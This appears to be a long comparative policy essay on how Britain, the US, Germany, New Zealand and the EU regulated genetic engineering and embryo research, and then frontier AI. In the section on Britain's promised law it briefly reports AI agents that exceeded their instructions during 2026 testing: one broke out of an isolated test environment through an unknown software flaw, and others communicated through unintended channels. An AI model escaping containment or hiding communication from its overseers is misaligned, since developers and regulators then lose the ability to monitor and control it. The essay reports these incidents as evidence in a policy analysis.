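British policy had a different starting point. In March 1973 a laboratory technician in London caught smallpox at work, and two visitors to her hospital ward caught it from her and died. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 extended workplace safety law to universities, and unions and employers had seats on the commission that oversaw it. Huzair argues that this history led officials to treat genetic engineering mainly as a danger to laboratory staff, which made it natural to involve the staff's unions.

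The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) first met in December 1976. It had eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four members representing the public, two members from industry and one from the universities. Laboratories sent it their proposals, and it advised on the precautions each experiment needed. From 1978 laboratories were legally required to submit their proposals.

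The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) was a corporatist body in a majoritarian state. The Labour government that created it was still trying to run the economy with the unions through the Social Contract. It needed neither a coalition partner nor a new act of Parliament to give them seats on GMAG. British unions therefore examined individual experiments while American unions could only lobby Congress.

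In December 1977 GMAG decided that only members who had no conflicting interest and had signed a confidentiality declaration could see commercially sensitive proposals. The education secretary, Shirley Williams, told the Commons that the union nominees had abstained from the vote and that none of them signed at first (Hansard, 1978). Three of the four had signed by March.

GMAG's representative told a Commons committee that members had agreed early on not to consider the social consequences of the research, which visibly surprised the MPs. Outsiders could not see how the group reached its decisions, and one geneticist compared it to a papal enclave.

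The unions lost influence in 1979, when a new chairman refused to give them time to consult their members. Ministers replaced GMAG in 1984, arguing that experts now considered the hazards real but smaller than they had feared (Hansard's *Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group*). The new committee kept places for employers and workers but dropped the public interest members, who had no large organisation behind them. Corporatism thus survived in this small field under Margaret Thatcher, who gave it little support elsewhere.

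### The German commission and the 1990 law

West Germany also began with guidelines tied to public funding. In 1984 the Bundestag appointed an Enquete commission on the opportunities and risks of gene technology, although ministers had already chosen the field as a key industry. In its January 1987 report, the commission recommended a five-year ban on releasing certain engineered microorganisms and, according to a later Bundestag motion, legally binding safety rules for laboratories and factories. The Greens, by then in parliament, wrote a dissent.

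The Bundestag did not pass a resolution on the report until 26 October 1989, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (1992). Less than two weeks later, a court in Kassel stopped the chemical company Hoechst from operating a plant that used engineered bacteria to make insulin. The judges held that nobody could run such a plant until parliament passed a law allowing it.

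Before this ruling, companies had been free to build without a law. Now they could not, so industry needed legislation quickly. Parliament passed the Genetic Engineering Act in spring 1990, and the upper house approved it just before a state election cost the governing parties their majority in that house. The act required permits or registration for laboratories and plants, and put members from unions, industry and environmental protection alongside the scientists on the national safety commission. After researchers and companies complained, parliament simplified the procedures in 1993.

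The commission's careful work supplied many of the ideas, but three years passed without a law. The court then changed what would happen if the politicians failed to agree, and they passed one within months.

### How a public tests its experts

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law at Harvard, uses these three countries to explain what she calls civic epistemology, the accepted ways in which a public tests expert claims. *Civic Epistemologies* extends the term to people's expectations of how the state should produce knowledge and use it in decisions. Her book *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares how the countries handled engineered crops, embryo research and related subjects. The table summarises her findings from the book and two articles, *Trading Uncertainties* (2008) and *Judgment Under Siege* (2005).

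| | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people trust an expert | Professional standing | Good judgement and a record of public service | Ability to speak for a recognised field or group |
| How they test a claim | Opponents attack it in public, often in court | They look for evidence that anyone can see | A committee considers every relevant viewpoint |
| How officials saw biotechnology | A stream of products | A new process that needed special care | A programme linking science, industry and the state |
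| Typical weakness | Constant accusations of bias | A small group can share the same mistake | Outsiders have little say once the committee exists |

These habits affected policy. In 1986 the White House decided that existing laws on food, drugs and pesticides could cover genetically engineered products, because molecular biologists had described their methods as precise and predictable. British officials regulated the process of genetic engineering itself and listened more to ecologists, who saw greater uncertainty. Germany tried harder to leave nothing unregulated. In 2004 the Bundestag required a national register of genetically modified crops and made their growers liable for contaminating neighbouring fields. Yet a month earlier, state authorities had admitted that such crops were growing on 29 undisclosed plots (Jasanoff, 2005, *In the democracies of DNA*).

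Britain's reliance on trusted individuals failed badly over "mad cow" disease. Official advisers had said the disease would not pass from cattle to people, but in 1996 the government had to admit that it probably had. The crisis cost the public sector an estimated £3.7 billion. Ministers responded by adding critics of biotechnology to a new advisory commission, which recommended the national debate that became GM Nation.

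Jasanoff's three styles do not follow Lijphart's typology. Britain and the United States are both majoritarian on the executives-parties dimension, but the British trusted insiders while the Americans cross-examined them. A country's electoral system therefore does not reliably predict what kind of evidence will convince its citizens.

This approach risks circular reasoning, because a scholar can infer a country's culture from its policies and then use the culture to explain them. American policy on embryonic stem cells is a hard case for Jasanoff. She describes the country as unusually keen on innovation, yet in 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for this research. She attributes the restriction to his need to keep religious conservatives in his coalition. That is plausible, but it explains the policy through electoral politics and does not depend on how Americans test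 experts.

### Whether adversarial procedure makes rules stricter

American regulators have to publish their reasoning and defend it against anyone who sues. Jasanoff's earlier book with Ronald Brickman and Thomas Ilgen, *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), compared the regulation of toxic substances in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. The American process was the most open and by far the most combative, and it demanded the most elaborate scientific proof. But the four countries ended up with broadly similar controls.

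David Vogel reached much the same conclusion about pollution in *National Styles of Regulation* (1986). British inspectors negotiated with companies and rarely prosecuted them, while American agencies wrote detailed rules and fought over them in court. Vogel thought Britain had controlled pollution about as effectively as the United States, with much less conflict.

Lawsuits could delay genetic engineering, as they could nuclear power. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the first approved outdoor test of engineered bacteria after the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and the test did not take place until 1987. Companies can use the same courts against precautions. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, because the agency that set it had not shown that the existing limit left a significant risk. The stricter limit took effect seven years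 later. In 1991 an appeals court overturned most of a federal ban on asbestos that had taken ten years to prepare.

A requirement to prove significant risk is especially hard to meet for dangers that nobody has yet experienced. It also encourages opponents of a rule to attack the science behind it. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed compulsory outside review of the science that agencies used. The first draft treated agency funding, but not company funding, as a possible conflict of interest for researchers. About two thirds of the 187 written comments were critical, and the office dropped that distinction.

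Vogel's later book, *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), provides the best evidence that adversarial procedure does not determine how strict rules are. He found that American rules on health and environmental risks were often stricter than European ones before 1990, but that new European rules have more often been stricter since. American procedure was adversarial throughout, and Vogel attributes the change to public pressure, the preferences of those in power and the standard of proof that officials required. His prominent cases may exaggerate the change, because James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues sampled 100 risks at random from a list of nearly 3,000 and found that Europe had become only slightly stricter relative to the United States. Neither result suggests that litigation reliably produces stricter rules.

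### The Warnock committee

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. IVF also gave scientists human embryos to study in the laboratory, and no British law covered them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, with members from medicine, law, social work and theology.

The committee had to decide how long researchers could keep an embryo alive. One of its members, the biologist Anne McLaren, explained that a visible line called the primitive streak forms at about two weeks and marks where the body will develop. In November 1983 the committee chose this as the basis for a limit of 14 days. Most biologists regarded development as continuous, with no natural boundary, but anyone could understand a limit in days, and an inspector could check it.

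The report, published in July 1984, recommended a licensing authority and a criminal penalty for anyone who kept an embryo beyond the limit. Three members of Warnock's committee opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research, so Jasanoff overstates the agreement when she credits Warnock with guiding the committee to a consensus.

Parliament was initially hostile to embryo research. In February 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a private member's bill to ban it, and opponents stopped the bill only by using up the time for debate. If the government had legislated at once, Parliament might well have banned the research. Instead the government consulted for several years, while the Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' professional body set up a voluntary licensing authority. Lord Mackay, then Lord Chancellor, later said that this arrangement had been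 a trial of Warnock's proposals and that the drafters had learned from it (Parallel Parliament's *In Vitro Fertilisation* (2018)). Scientists also used the delay to explain to MPs how research could help prevent inherited disease.

Ministers took no side on research and allowed a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. The bill had two alternative clauses, one permitting research under licence and the other banning it. MPs rejected a ban by a majority of 171 on 23 April 1990, according to *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote* by The Christian Institute, which opposes such research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that year and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to license clinics and research.

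The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 is one of Britain's most admired pieces of technology regulation, and some people have called for AI regulation to copy the Warnock process that led to it. The Act's success depended on a majoritarian government choosing not to use its majority to force it through. Neither party had imposed the law on the other, so neither had a reason to repeal it after the next election.

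Warnock thought that her proposals got through Parliament only because of the fixed limit, according to an interview reported by BioEdge. But a clear limit was not enough in the United States. The Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that an American government report proposed a 14-day limit in 1979, five years before Warnock, but the proposal never became law. Congress later banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, which left privately funded work without a national limit.

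The licensing authority helped the British law last because it could judge new techniques without waiting for a new act. Parliament widened the permitted purposes of research in 2001 and revised the law in 2008. In 2010 the coalition government planned to break up the authority and share out its functions, but dropped the plan after a consultation.

The 14-day limit also stopped very little research for more than thirty years, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory that long. Two teams came close to 14 days in 2016, and the authority has since proposed extending the limit to 28 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, says rapid scientific advances are increasingly testing the act and wants the government to update it now.

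### Germany's embryo law

Ernst Benda, a former president of the Constitutional Court, led West Germany's counterpart to Warnock's committee, but German law became much stricter than Britain's. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to create an embryo for any purpose except pregnancy. Doctors could implant no more than three embryos at a time, and only in the woman whose eggs they had used. The law aimed to prevent spare embryos and so avoid disputes over them.

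Jasanoff relates this to Germany's memory of Nazi medicine and its constitutional protection of human dignity. Federalism also mattered, because the national parliament had no general power over fertility medicine until 1994. It could pass criminal laws, so it wrote a list of crimes instead of creating a licensing authority.

A list of crimes is harder to adapt, because every change has to go through parliament. In 2002 the Bundestag allowed scientists to import embryonic stem cells, but only if the cells already existed on a fixed date before the vote. This was the compromise motion in the debate that Landwehr and Holzinger studied. Legislators moved the date once, in 2008, and in 2011 they allowed genetic testing of IVF embryos in limited cases. Germany's ban on creating embryos for research has lasted as long as the British law that permits it, although the ban came from a coalition system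 and the British law from a majoritarian one.

### New Zealand's commission after electoral reform

New Zealand's new electoral system gave a small party enough influence to start an inquiry. After the 1999 election, Labour and its coalition partner lacked a majority and relied on the Greens, who wanted genetic modification investigated. The government appointed a royal commission in May 2000, and researchers and companies agreed to suspend field trials while it worked. The four commissioners were a former chief justice, a doctor, a scientist and a bishop. They heard about 400 witnesses and other interested people over more than three months, according to Scoop's *About the Royal Commission on Genetic Modification*.

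The commission reported in July 2001. It rejected both a country free of genetic modification and unrestricted use, and recommended proceeding carefully under the theme of "preserving opportunities". Labour and the opposition welcomed the report, but the Greens, who had secured the inquiry, were outraged, according to the trade news site Just Food.

They did get a delay in October 2001, when the government announced a two-year ban on commercial releases. The Greens then said that they would not support any government that let the ban expire. Proportional representation had made the Greens useful to Labour, but after the 2002 election Labour found another small party to support it instead, and the ban ended in 2003.

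The Ministry for the Environment (2001) listed the permanent bodies that the commission had also proposed to continue its work. One was a parliamentary commissioner to monitor biotechnology independently, but the government never created the post. Another was a Bioethics Council to advise on ethical and cultural questions after hearing from the public. It began work in 2002, and a National-led government abolished it in 2009.

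## Advanced AI in the British Parliament and the US Congress

Britain took six years to turn the Warnock report on embryo research into law. The delay carried little risk because no laboratory could yet keep an embryo alive beyond the limit the report proposed. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, changes every few months, so newer models can easily replace the ones a parliamentary inquiry set out to examine before it finishes.

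It is commonly believed that in majoritarian politics a government with a secure majority can act quickly, and that conflict between two large parties distorts technical questions. The British and American records bear on both beliefs. Britain is the better test of whether a secure majority allows quick action, because its government controls the Commons. Since hardly anything passes in Congress without votes from both parties, the American record is the better test of how party conflict affects technical questions.

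### Britain's promised law

Labour campaigned in the July 2024 election on a promise of binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won 411 of 650 seats with about 34 percent of the vote, so no other party could have stopped a bill in the Commons, but ministers did not introduce one. A year later, they were still giving different signals. Asked whether the government's AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), a minister, replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. A week later, Twycross (2025), writing as a minister to another peer, said the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

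That approach suits a bank or hospital that buys an AI product, because a regulator already supervises it, but not a danger that arises inside a developer's laboratory. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister's statement to the Commons on 7 September. Hundreds of other agents communicated through unintended channels for several days. All the incidents happened during testing or development, before there was any point of use to regulate.

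Narayan told MPs that existing security advice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If so, Britain needed better practice more than new law. But the AI Security Institute knew the advice as well as anyone and also had an incident, and the companies had no obligation to follow the advice.

### The Lords and the Warnock model

Peers had raised the subject months earlier. On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, questioned his own party's minister about superintelligent AI, usually defined as AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Hansard (2026) records that he quoted the head of MI5 on autonomous systems that might evade human control, and the AI Security Institute on a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He also accepted that AI had great potential and that ministers were trying to encourage both regulation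 and investment. In February the Lords discussed a moratorium on developing superintelligence. Peers do not face election, so they can more easily spend time on a danger that few voters mention.

The debates included an appeal to the Warnock model, which had given Britain a lasting rule on embryo research. But that rule did not stop any work already under way, and an inspector could easily check compliance. A limit on frontier AI would stop work that companies are already doing at great expense, and there is no agreement on where to set it. Britain also had its own embryo researchers to license, whereas most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

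The AI Security Institute could give legislators a working system to copy, as the voluntary licensing authority for embryo research did, although the institute tests models rather than licensing them.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development and use of superintelligent AI in Britain. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Members of the US Congress had a similar aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both countries.

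The hardest part of such a bill is defining which AI systems it covers. An earlier draft, ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*, covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or circumvent the armed forces, the government or the intelligence services. This describes the outcome people fear, but a developer may not know whether a system can do these things until it exists. To stop it from being built, officials would also need an earlier sign they could measure, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a dangerous task. Either might catch harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

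Three days after Sobel introduced his bill, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among them. Fifteen were former ministers, and another was a former head of the civil service. The group was unusually broad but included only about one in twenty members of the two Houses.

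*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government refused to support the ban but was still exploring narrower measures on national security. A backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government support, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable. Sobel argued that the bill would still force the government to confront the threat. He had also joined a coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who wanted binding regulation of the most powerful AI.

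### Two committees with different dangers in mind

Within ten weeks, two parliamentary committees called for new AI law. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is made up of MPs and peers. It held ten hearings with academics, campaigners, companies and the AI minister. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (14 September 2026), recommends an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee objects that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

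This committee was most concerned about dangers already affecting people, including sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. Someone worried about a system escaping human control could support the same bill but want quite different clauses. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a Commons Library briefing for MPs, also notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

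The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more directly at frontier AI. Seven of its eleven members were Labour, including the chair, Liam Byrne. Two were Conservatives and two were Liberal Democrats. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne described "disarray among the tech giants" over the necessary rules and said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

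The order of witnesses was useful because companies had to answer specific accusations in public within hours, and officials then had to respond to both the accusations and the companies' answers. The Danish lay panels and the Windscale inquiry also allowed this kind of cross-examination, and a select committee could arrange it without a minister's permission.

The committee published its report on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements and proposes five approaches that it wants the government to combine:

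- targeted laws against known risks
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm
- digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights companies infringe
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm
- an international convention on AI safety

A general duty to prevent harm would cover dangers that nobody has listed yet, much as Britain's embryology authority could judge new techniques without a new act. But courts or a regulator would have to decide how much a developer should have foreseen. Targeted laws are clearer but go out of date sooner.

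The report's summary presents these proposals as the view of the whole committee and mentions no dissent, though the committee's minutes would record any formal votes. Labour had a majority on the committee, so MPs from the governing party had backed the conclusion that their own government lacked the powers it needed, and ministers could not dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

### An institute without legal powers

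The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. It began in 2023 under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, and Labour kept it. It is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that its access to models depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. This does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the developer's.

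This was a practical problem in autumn 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs on 12 October that the government had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By then the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The word "retain" suggests that ministers had thought they might lose this access, and the US government's involvement shows that the decision was not entirely up to Britain or the companies.

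Voluntary access has some advantages. Companies may be more candid with scientists who cannot fine them, and the institute could start work without waiting for Parliament. A legal power might also do little against a developer with no business in Britain. But cooperation is most likely to fail when a test could embarrass a company or delay an important release. Byrne gave an example when he questioned Burnham in November, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe.

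The institute is also insecure because no statute protects it. Ministers could close it without a vote in Parliament, as an earlier government closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. Its influence depends on whether the prime minister listens to it, as he did in late November.

### What Burnham offered

On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) warned Burnham in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed how uncertain this was. The next day Downing Street published the letter and Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that he called for urgent international agreement.

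He also set out four principles: control at every level, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, welcomed them as an echo of his committee's report. The principles are so broad that the table matches them only approximately with the ten gaps.

| Gap the committee identified | Closest part of Burnham's principles |
|---|---|
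| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | None |
| No legal power to obtain models for testing | None, though experts might work inside the labs |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | People keep control "at every level" |
| No duty to provide safety evidence before release | Developers are open about what they know |
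| No compulsory incident reporting | Developers report incidents rapidly |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | People can intervene when AI goes wrong |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Developers keep models in the hands of "good actors" |
| Weak liability and redress | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None |

The gap on irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot recall one after publishing it.

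None of the four principles creates a legal duty. Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation leading to the G20. He said some people in the AI companies had told him that intervention was needed. By convention, ministers have until mid-January 2027 to reply in full to the committee's report.

### How quickly Britain acted

Ministers moved fastest where they did not need a new law. They committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. They also created a taskforce, led by Lord Vallance, that reports to the prime minister. Two pilot programmes used AI to find and deal with 1,352 security flaws across 18 government departments.

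They could also legislate quickly when they wanted to. The government already had a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Lords, meant to protect services such as hospitals, energy and water. On 19 October, six days after Byrne's hearing, it tabled an amendment to deal with AI-related cyber risks. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that consultation with industry would follow, as would secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an act.

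*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026, in *UnHerd*) argued that the amendment was far broader than its setting suggested. If an energy company relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, demand tests and impose penalties. Smith also objected that the amendment came at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

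She also feared that developers would keep their best models out of Britain. Research she cited found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI statute that could have caused this, but the figure shows that companies treat Britain as a market they can leave until later, which gives ministers a reason to hesitate.

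Majoritarian governments can therefore act quickly, but that does not mean they will. More than two years after Labour's election promise, Britain still had no law designed for frontier AI because the government had not introduced a bill. No coalition partner had blocked such a law, and neither had the Lords or a court. Sobel, Hunt and Byrne could not make the government introduce a bill, even though all three belonged to the governing party.

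If Labour had needed a small party's votes, that party might have forced the government to address the issue, as the Greens did over genetic modification when they supported New Zealand's government from outside the coalition. But the small party could equally have been the one most worried about investment. Concentrated power made the outcome depend on a few people's priorities. Labour's majority was much the same after Burnham replaced Keir Starmer in July 2026, but Burnham gave the AI minister a place at cabinet meetings and, in September, promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

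The late amendment also shows the drawbacks of legislating quickly. Britain had two years to publish a draft, hear objections and build support among the other parties. When ministers add a power to another bill in a week, MPs have less chance to notice mistakes, and the power has fewer defenders when a new government wants to remove it.

### Forums and a task force in Congress

Congress began with cross-party inquiries. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, hosted nine AI Insight Forums with one other Democrat and two Republicans. More than 150 people took part, including technology executives, trade unionists, researchers and campaigners. One forum dealt with catastrophic risk. At the first, Schumer asked whether the government had a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand.

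The forums took place behind closed doors. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, complained that this let the richest companies lobby senators out of public view. There was agreement that somebody should regulate AI but no agreement on a rule, and the organisers' report of May 2024 left the details of safety law to the Senate's committees. The report also called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research.

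The House of Representatives set up a task force in February 2024 with twelve members from each party. Its leaders knew the subject unusually well. The Republican Jay Obernolte has a master's degree in AI, and the Democrat Ted Lieu studied computer science. In December the task force published 89 recommendations on subjects including privacy, health care, farming and intellectual property, and favoured adapting existing regulation step by step. Like the report of Germany's AI commission, its report had no chapter on losing control of advanced systems. The task force was split equally between the parties, as the board of the Office of Technology Assessment had been, but unlike that office it had no permanent research staff, and its work ended with that Congress.

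In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would have given the American AI Safety Institute a legal basis, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill requiring developers to submit advanced systems to a government testing programme before deploying them. The main AI measure that Congress passed, the Take It Down Act of 2025, deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The victims were easy to identify, and few companies wanted to defend the practice.

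### Policy that changes with the president

With little legislation from Congress, presidents made policy by executive order. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their safety tests to the government for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used. He imposed the requirement without a vote in Congress and did not need the industry's agreement.

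Because Congress had not enacted Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a later president could revoke it alone. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis towards national security and competition. A bill to establish the institute in law had stalled in the Senate. It would have given Congress a say in any decision to abolish the institute, though it would not have guaranteed the institute's funding or influence.

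Biden's order and its repeal are the best American evidence that party conflict affects AI policy, because the technical case for reporting safety tests did not change with the inauguration. Yet party positions are less fixed than this suggests. When Burnham spoke of "guardrails" in November 2026, he said he was borrowing Trump's word.

### Whether Congress may overrule the states

American states began to legislate where Congress had not. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law that year. Several leading developers are based in California, so the state's rules can affect models used worldwide.

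Opponents of state AI laws want Congress to pre-empt them, either by overriding them with federal law or by forbidding states to enforce them. They argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies and slow the country in its competition with China. Defenders reply that pre-emption without a strong federal standard would leave no binding rules. Many on both sides would accept one national law, but they disagree about how strict it should be and whether states could go further.

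In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

| Vote in 2025 | Result | What it shows about party conflict over AI |
|---|---|---|
| House, Take It Down Act | 409 to 2 | Both parties supported a narrow measure |
| House, budget bill containing the freeze on state AI laws | 215 to 214 | Very little, because the bill was mainly about tax and spending |
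| Senate, removal of the freeze | 99 to 1 | Both parties opposed this form of pre-emption |

The narrow House vote is a poor measure of support for the AI provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the provision and would have opposed it. In the Senate, the vote to remove the provision made senators seem more united than they were. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the provision's main supporter, but then rejected the compromise because she thought it would weaken protections for children and musicians. Once the provision was certain to lose, Cruz voted to remove it too.

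Later in 2025, supporters of pre-emption tried again, but failed to add it to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state's law, so the state laws stood unless a court struck them down or Congress pre-empted them.

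### What party conflict does and does not explain

The main division over state laws was within the Republican party. Hawley and Blackburn distrusted the technology companies, Cruz wanted fewer restrictions, and governors and state attorneys general of both parties defended their own powers. In Westminster, too, the sharpest disagreement was within the Labour party, between ministers and backbenchers. On this evidence, two-party conflict has not yet made the danger of advanced AI a simple question of party loyalty in either legislature.

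Votes are an incomplete guide to conflict, though. American party leaders decide which bills reach the floor and tend to hold back those that would divide their own party or give the other a success. A bill that both parties quietly abandon leaves no record of a conflict. The Take It Down Act passed by a huge margin partly because it was narrow enough to get a vote, while most proposals to license or test frontier models stayed in committee.

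The cross-party work had a different weakness. Schumer's forums and the House task force kept discussion civil by setting aside the question of what developers should be forbidden to do. Byrne's committee was more specific about which powers were missing, perhaps because a select committee can make demands without having to win votes for a bill.

In September 2026 the Senate was still working on a national framework. Campaign groups urged senators to include binding safety standards and independent testing, and to let states go further than federal law. In November the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, published *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, which proposed a single committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of AI systems automating AI research. Such a committee could prevent several permanent committees from making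 competing claims to a bill, a kind of rivalry that helped defeat Kennedy's bill on genetic research in 1977. The House, the Senate and the president would still have to agree on what it produced.

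## Advanced AI in Germany, other coalition systems and the European Union

The European Union has more veto players than the United States, yet it has a binding law on frontier AI and Congress has not passed one. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for the developers of general-purpose models. The act applies directly in all 27 member states, so Germany's Bundestag did not write its own rules. It spent the first half of 2026 deciding who would enforce the EU's.

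### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which voters elect by proportional representation, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on the same text. In the Council, a bill normally needs the support of 55 percent of governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Four or more governments can block it if they represent more than 35 percent of the population.

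The Commission's original proposal regulated AI according to its use, which left no obvious place for a model that can do almost anything.

| Date | Who | Position on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission | No specific rules |
| December 2022 | Council | Some high-risk duties, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament | Every developer of a "foundation model" must assess and reduce its risks |
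| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | All three institutions | Basic duties for all models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk" |

France, Germany and Italy resisted most strongly, arguing that the act should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to self-regulation. They have about 47 percent of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the act. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris start-up with a former digital minister among its advisers, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Germany had similar hopes for Aleph Alpha, whose investors included Bosch and SAP.

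Germany then had a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, and the Green-led economy ministry helped negotiate the joint paper. Franziska Brantner, a Green junior minister there, defended it in public. In March 2026, when she was in opposition, she told the Bundestag that the AI Act was "our first line of defence". The final act is stricter than the paper, so she may have come to value the compromise. But having a green party in the cabinet did not make Germany cautious about AI, although it had made the country cautious about nuclear reactors.

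The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks. Under the compromise, all developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce any serious dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. These duties began in August 2025. The act gave the Commission power, from August 2026, to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, to order a model off the market.

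France, Germany and Italy did get a code of practice, although it now had a law behind it. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the act. Independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand people from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and campaigners thought this gave the developers too much influence. The code appeared in July 2025, about two months late. It requires companies to assess the risks of losing control of a model and of someone using it for cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation or weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show that it complies with the act in some other way.

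The many veto players did not prevent this law, partly because the rules on models were attached to a bill that nearly every government already wanted. A government that objected to the rules risked delaying the whole bill. The institutions therefore agreed on the rules about a year after the release of ChatGPT, which is quick by EU standards.

Bargaining weakened the Parliament's version, which would have made every developer of a foundation model assess its risks. This may not matter much for catastrophic risk, since the most dangerous models are likely to be above the threshold. It is a more serious weakness that the duties depend on a company putting its model on the European market, because they have the least force over a system that a developer keeps for its own use in another country.

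### Germany's law on supervision

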